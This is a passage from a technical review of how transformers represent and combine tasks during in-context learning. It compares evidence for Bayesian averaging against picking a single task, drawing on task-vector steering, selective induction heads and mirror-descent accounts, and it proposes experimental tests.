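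The last row uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A network that picks one task might also score as low as 0.11. A state at the nearer corner is 0.32 from a posterior split 80 to 20, but only 0.07 from one split 99 to 1. An average that includes many positions where the posterior is nearly certain could therefore hide picking at the few uncertain ones.

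The weights also followed the posterior as the context grew, which is harder to explain if the network picks one task. In the two-rule case, after one example, a network that picks would give the active rule an average weight of 0.80 across prompts, while one that averages would give it 0.68.

Yan and colleagues then directly replaced the blend in the hidden state with one that had randomly chosen weights, and compared the output with the tasks' predictions blended using the same weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the output should be 50% of the first task's prediction plus 30% of the second's and 20% of the third's.

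In the Markov model, the mean KL divergence from this target, which is the extra loss from using the predicted probabilities instead of the correct ones, fell from 0.23 to 0.06 nats. For dice, it fell from 0.11 to 0.03 nats, and the error in regression fell from 2.8 to 1.1. Using only the task with the largest weight gave 0.09 nats in the Markov model. This worked well near the corners of the triangle but poorly in the middle, where the tasks have similar weights.

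In a control experiment with the same plane but two corners of the triangle swapped, the divergence was 0.14 nats, so the positions of the individual tasks matter. Together, these results show that the later layers turn a blended state into a blended prediction instead of rounding the state to the nearest task.

Yan and colleagues found a similar shift in the language model that Bigelow and colleagues studied. They used three personas, and the weight on the persona in the prompt rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128 statements, while the weights on the other two fell to nearly zero. These weights can't be checked against an exact posterior, because none exists for personas.

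### New tasks and hidden brackets

The triangle describes stored tasks. To study new ones, Yan and colleagues trained models on three main tasks, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks, which supplied the other 10%. With many minor tasks, the models also learned to handle tasks they had not seen in training. The hidden states for these new tasks were almost at right angles to the plane of the triangle.

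The experimenters then suppressed either the task-vector directions or a few others, found by searching for the directions that mattered most for the minor tasks. The table shows how much of the benefit from context each change removed. A value above 100% means the predictions were worse than without context.

| Data | Task-vector directions: main tasks | Task-vector directions: new tasks | Other directions: main tasks | Other directions: new tasks |
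|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions removed only 2% to 3% of the benefit for new tasks. A single network can thus use both retrieval and estimation while keeping them largely separate.

Random directions in a 128-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the angle alone is weak evidence. But early in the training of a Markov model, the directions that mattered for new tasks overlapped with the task vectors five to nine times as much as chance would predict. Training then separated the two, and the overlap fell to chance level as the model learned to handle new tasks.

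Adding minor tasks also leaves less data for each. When Yan and colleagues kept each minor task's share of the data constant, the Markov model still relied on retrieval with up to 256 minor tasks. The shift towards estimation therefore came mainly from less data per task, not from the number of tasks.

In the last type of data, each task was a balanced string of 20 brackets, known as a Dyck string, scattered among random tokens. The hidden state mostly reflected the full list of brackets so far, rather than a choice of one task or a set of weights over several. This list left only 2% to 4% of the variation in the hidden states unexplained, while a running count of unclosed brackets, which one might expect the model to keep, left 58% to 84% unexplained.

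The model had apparently kept a record of the evidence, which is enough for Bayesian prediction because the possible tasks are exactly the strings that begin with the brackets seen so far. But the hidden state keeps changing with the whole history, so it never settles at a fixed point for each task, and an average over contexts can't describe it. Markov chains that depend on up to ten previous tokens did not cause this problem, as long as the analysis included all of those tokens.

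### When attention settles on one position

The best evidence for picking comes from *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025), which used a different kind of task. The table of transition probabilities is fixed, but which earlier token the next one depends on varies between sequences. In one sequence it might always be the previous token, and in another the token three steps back. The model has to infer this distance, called the lag, from the context.

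They show how three attention layers can solve the task:

1. The first layer gives each lag a score at every position. The score is the probability of the token there if that lag were the right one, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all lags.
2. The second layer averages each lag's scores over the context.
3. The third layer attends to the tokens that the different lags point to, with weights proportional to exp(β × average score).

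The output map then applies the table of transition probabilities to whatever the third layer has copied. The learned number β determines whether the third layer weighs the lags or picks one. If two lags have average scores of 0.65 and 0.35, β = 2 gives them 65% and 35% of the attention, while β = 50 gives nearly all of it to the first. Trained transformers had a large β, so their attention concentrated on a single token.

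The selection is winner-take-all only in the last step. In the constructed circuit, the second layer still holds a score for every lag, so one layer can weigh the lags and the next can pick one. Picking one also does little harm to predictions in this task, because a sequence of 128 tokens usually identifies the lag. The difference between picking and weighing would matter in short contexts, because a fixed β responds to the average score regardless of how many tokens produced it, whereas a Bayesian predictor would be less certain after ten tokens than after a hundred.

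*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) changes the data so that each token draws its own lag at random, which makes picking a single lag wrong. In one sequence, for example, 70% of the tokens might depend on the previous token and 30% on the one before that. These proportions are the hidden task and differ between sequences. Because they describe how the data are generated rather than uncertainty about the task, a model needs them even with unlimited context.

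Choosing the most probable set of proportions isn't optimal either. Suppose there are two lags, all proportions are equally likely beforehand, and one token is known to have used lag 1. The most probable proportion for lag 1 is then 100%, but the best prediction uses the probability-weighted average of all possible proportions, which is 2/3.

The exact average is hard to calculate here because the lags are hidden. D'Angelo and Flammarion propose that transformers approximate it with mirror descent, an optimisation method suited to weights that must be positive and sum to one. Each step multiplies every weight by an exponential of its gradient and then rescales them all. After one step from equal weights, the estimate for lag g is proportional to

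exp(β × average responsibility of lag g)

The responsibility of lag g for a token is the probability that lag g produced it, assuming all lags are equally common. With two lags, if the table gives a token a probability of 0.6 under lag 1 and 0.2 under lag 2, the responsibilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The selective induction head uses the same scores.

D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that one step of the method approximates the Bayesian average when there is little evidence. Three-layer transformers trained from scratch matched the accuracy of the one-step estimate, and their attention patterns resembled those of a hand-built version. These transformers were nearly as accurate as the best possible predictor on short sequences, but less so on longer ones. A five-layer transformer was about as accurate as two steps. Many more steps would not help, because the method would converge on the single most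 probable set of proportions.

Almost the same circuit picks a single lag when each sequence has only one and blends several when each sequence mixes them. Softmax attention allows both, and the training data seem to determine how sharp the attention becomes.

### Tests for a discrete step

The two methods should differ most when the evidence in the prompt is balanced. In the two-rule example, if the prompt contains equal numbers of examples for each rule, averaging should give probabilities of 50% and 50%, while picking should give 80% and 20%. A prompt that identifies the task, as the selectors did, can't distinguish the methods because it leaves no uncertainty about the task.

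Experiments have partly addressed this question. Pathak and colleagues used short prompts, which favour averaging. In language models, *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports that one model can perform several in-context tasks in superposition. The paper also constructs a three-layer transformer that computes what share of the examples follows a given task. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) extends the test to families of tasks, comparing the probability a network implicitly assigns to each family with the exact posterior.

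For such families, *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) shows how averaging would work. If a transformer trained on Markov chains of different orders predicts optimally, its output is a weighted mixture of the predictions of models each trained on a single order. In a long context, nearly all the weight goes to the true order, even if a higher order could also describe the data. Averaging therefore favors the simpler explanation without a separate selection step.

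Another test is to insert a blend of two task vectors and vary the proportions. In the two-rule example, if the later layers average, the probability of one rule's answer should rise steadily, as 0.2 + 0.6w, as that rule's weight w goes from 0 to 1. If they pick one rule, the probability should stay at 0.2 and then jump to 0.8 near the midpoint. Yan and colleagues' steering experiments are a version of this test, and their results favour averaging. Gibson and colleagues swapped whole task vectors between Markov chains, so their result is compatible with either averaging or picking.

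Blending shows what the later layers do with a mixed state, but not how often such states arise naturally. To find out, one could collect many prompts with a posterior close to 80 to 20 and plot the weight on the likelier task in each hidden state. A network that picks one task would produce two peaks, near 0 and 1, while a network that averages would produce one peak near 0.8. Average weights can't distinguish the two, because a network that picked each task in proportion to its posterior probability would have the same averages as one that weighed them. The separate clusters that form during training can't distinguish them either, since even blended states gather near the corners once the evidence is one-sided. Yan and colleagues report averages, distances and percentile ranges for the weights, but not their distribution at a fixed posterior.

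In language models, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found a pattern closer to all-or-nothing. Information about the task's identity was present fairly continuously throughout the prompt, but a representation that could make the model perform the task when transferred to a prompt without examples appeared only sporadically, at certain key tokens. This suggests that a usable task vector can switch on and off between positions, but it doesn't show that the vector holds only one task when it is on.

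Varying the order of the evidence would be another test. With dice or the two rules, only the totals matter, so three examples for rule A followed by three for rule B should have the same effect as the reverse. A network that commits early would tend to keep its first choice until the opposing evidence was well ahead, then switch in one step. An averaging network might also be sensitive to order if it gave recent examples more weight, so the experiment would have to track the hidden state after each example and check whether it jumps between corners or passes through the middle. None of the experiments described here varied the order in this way.
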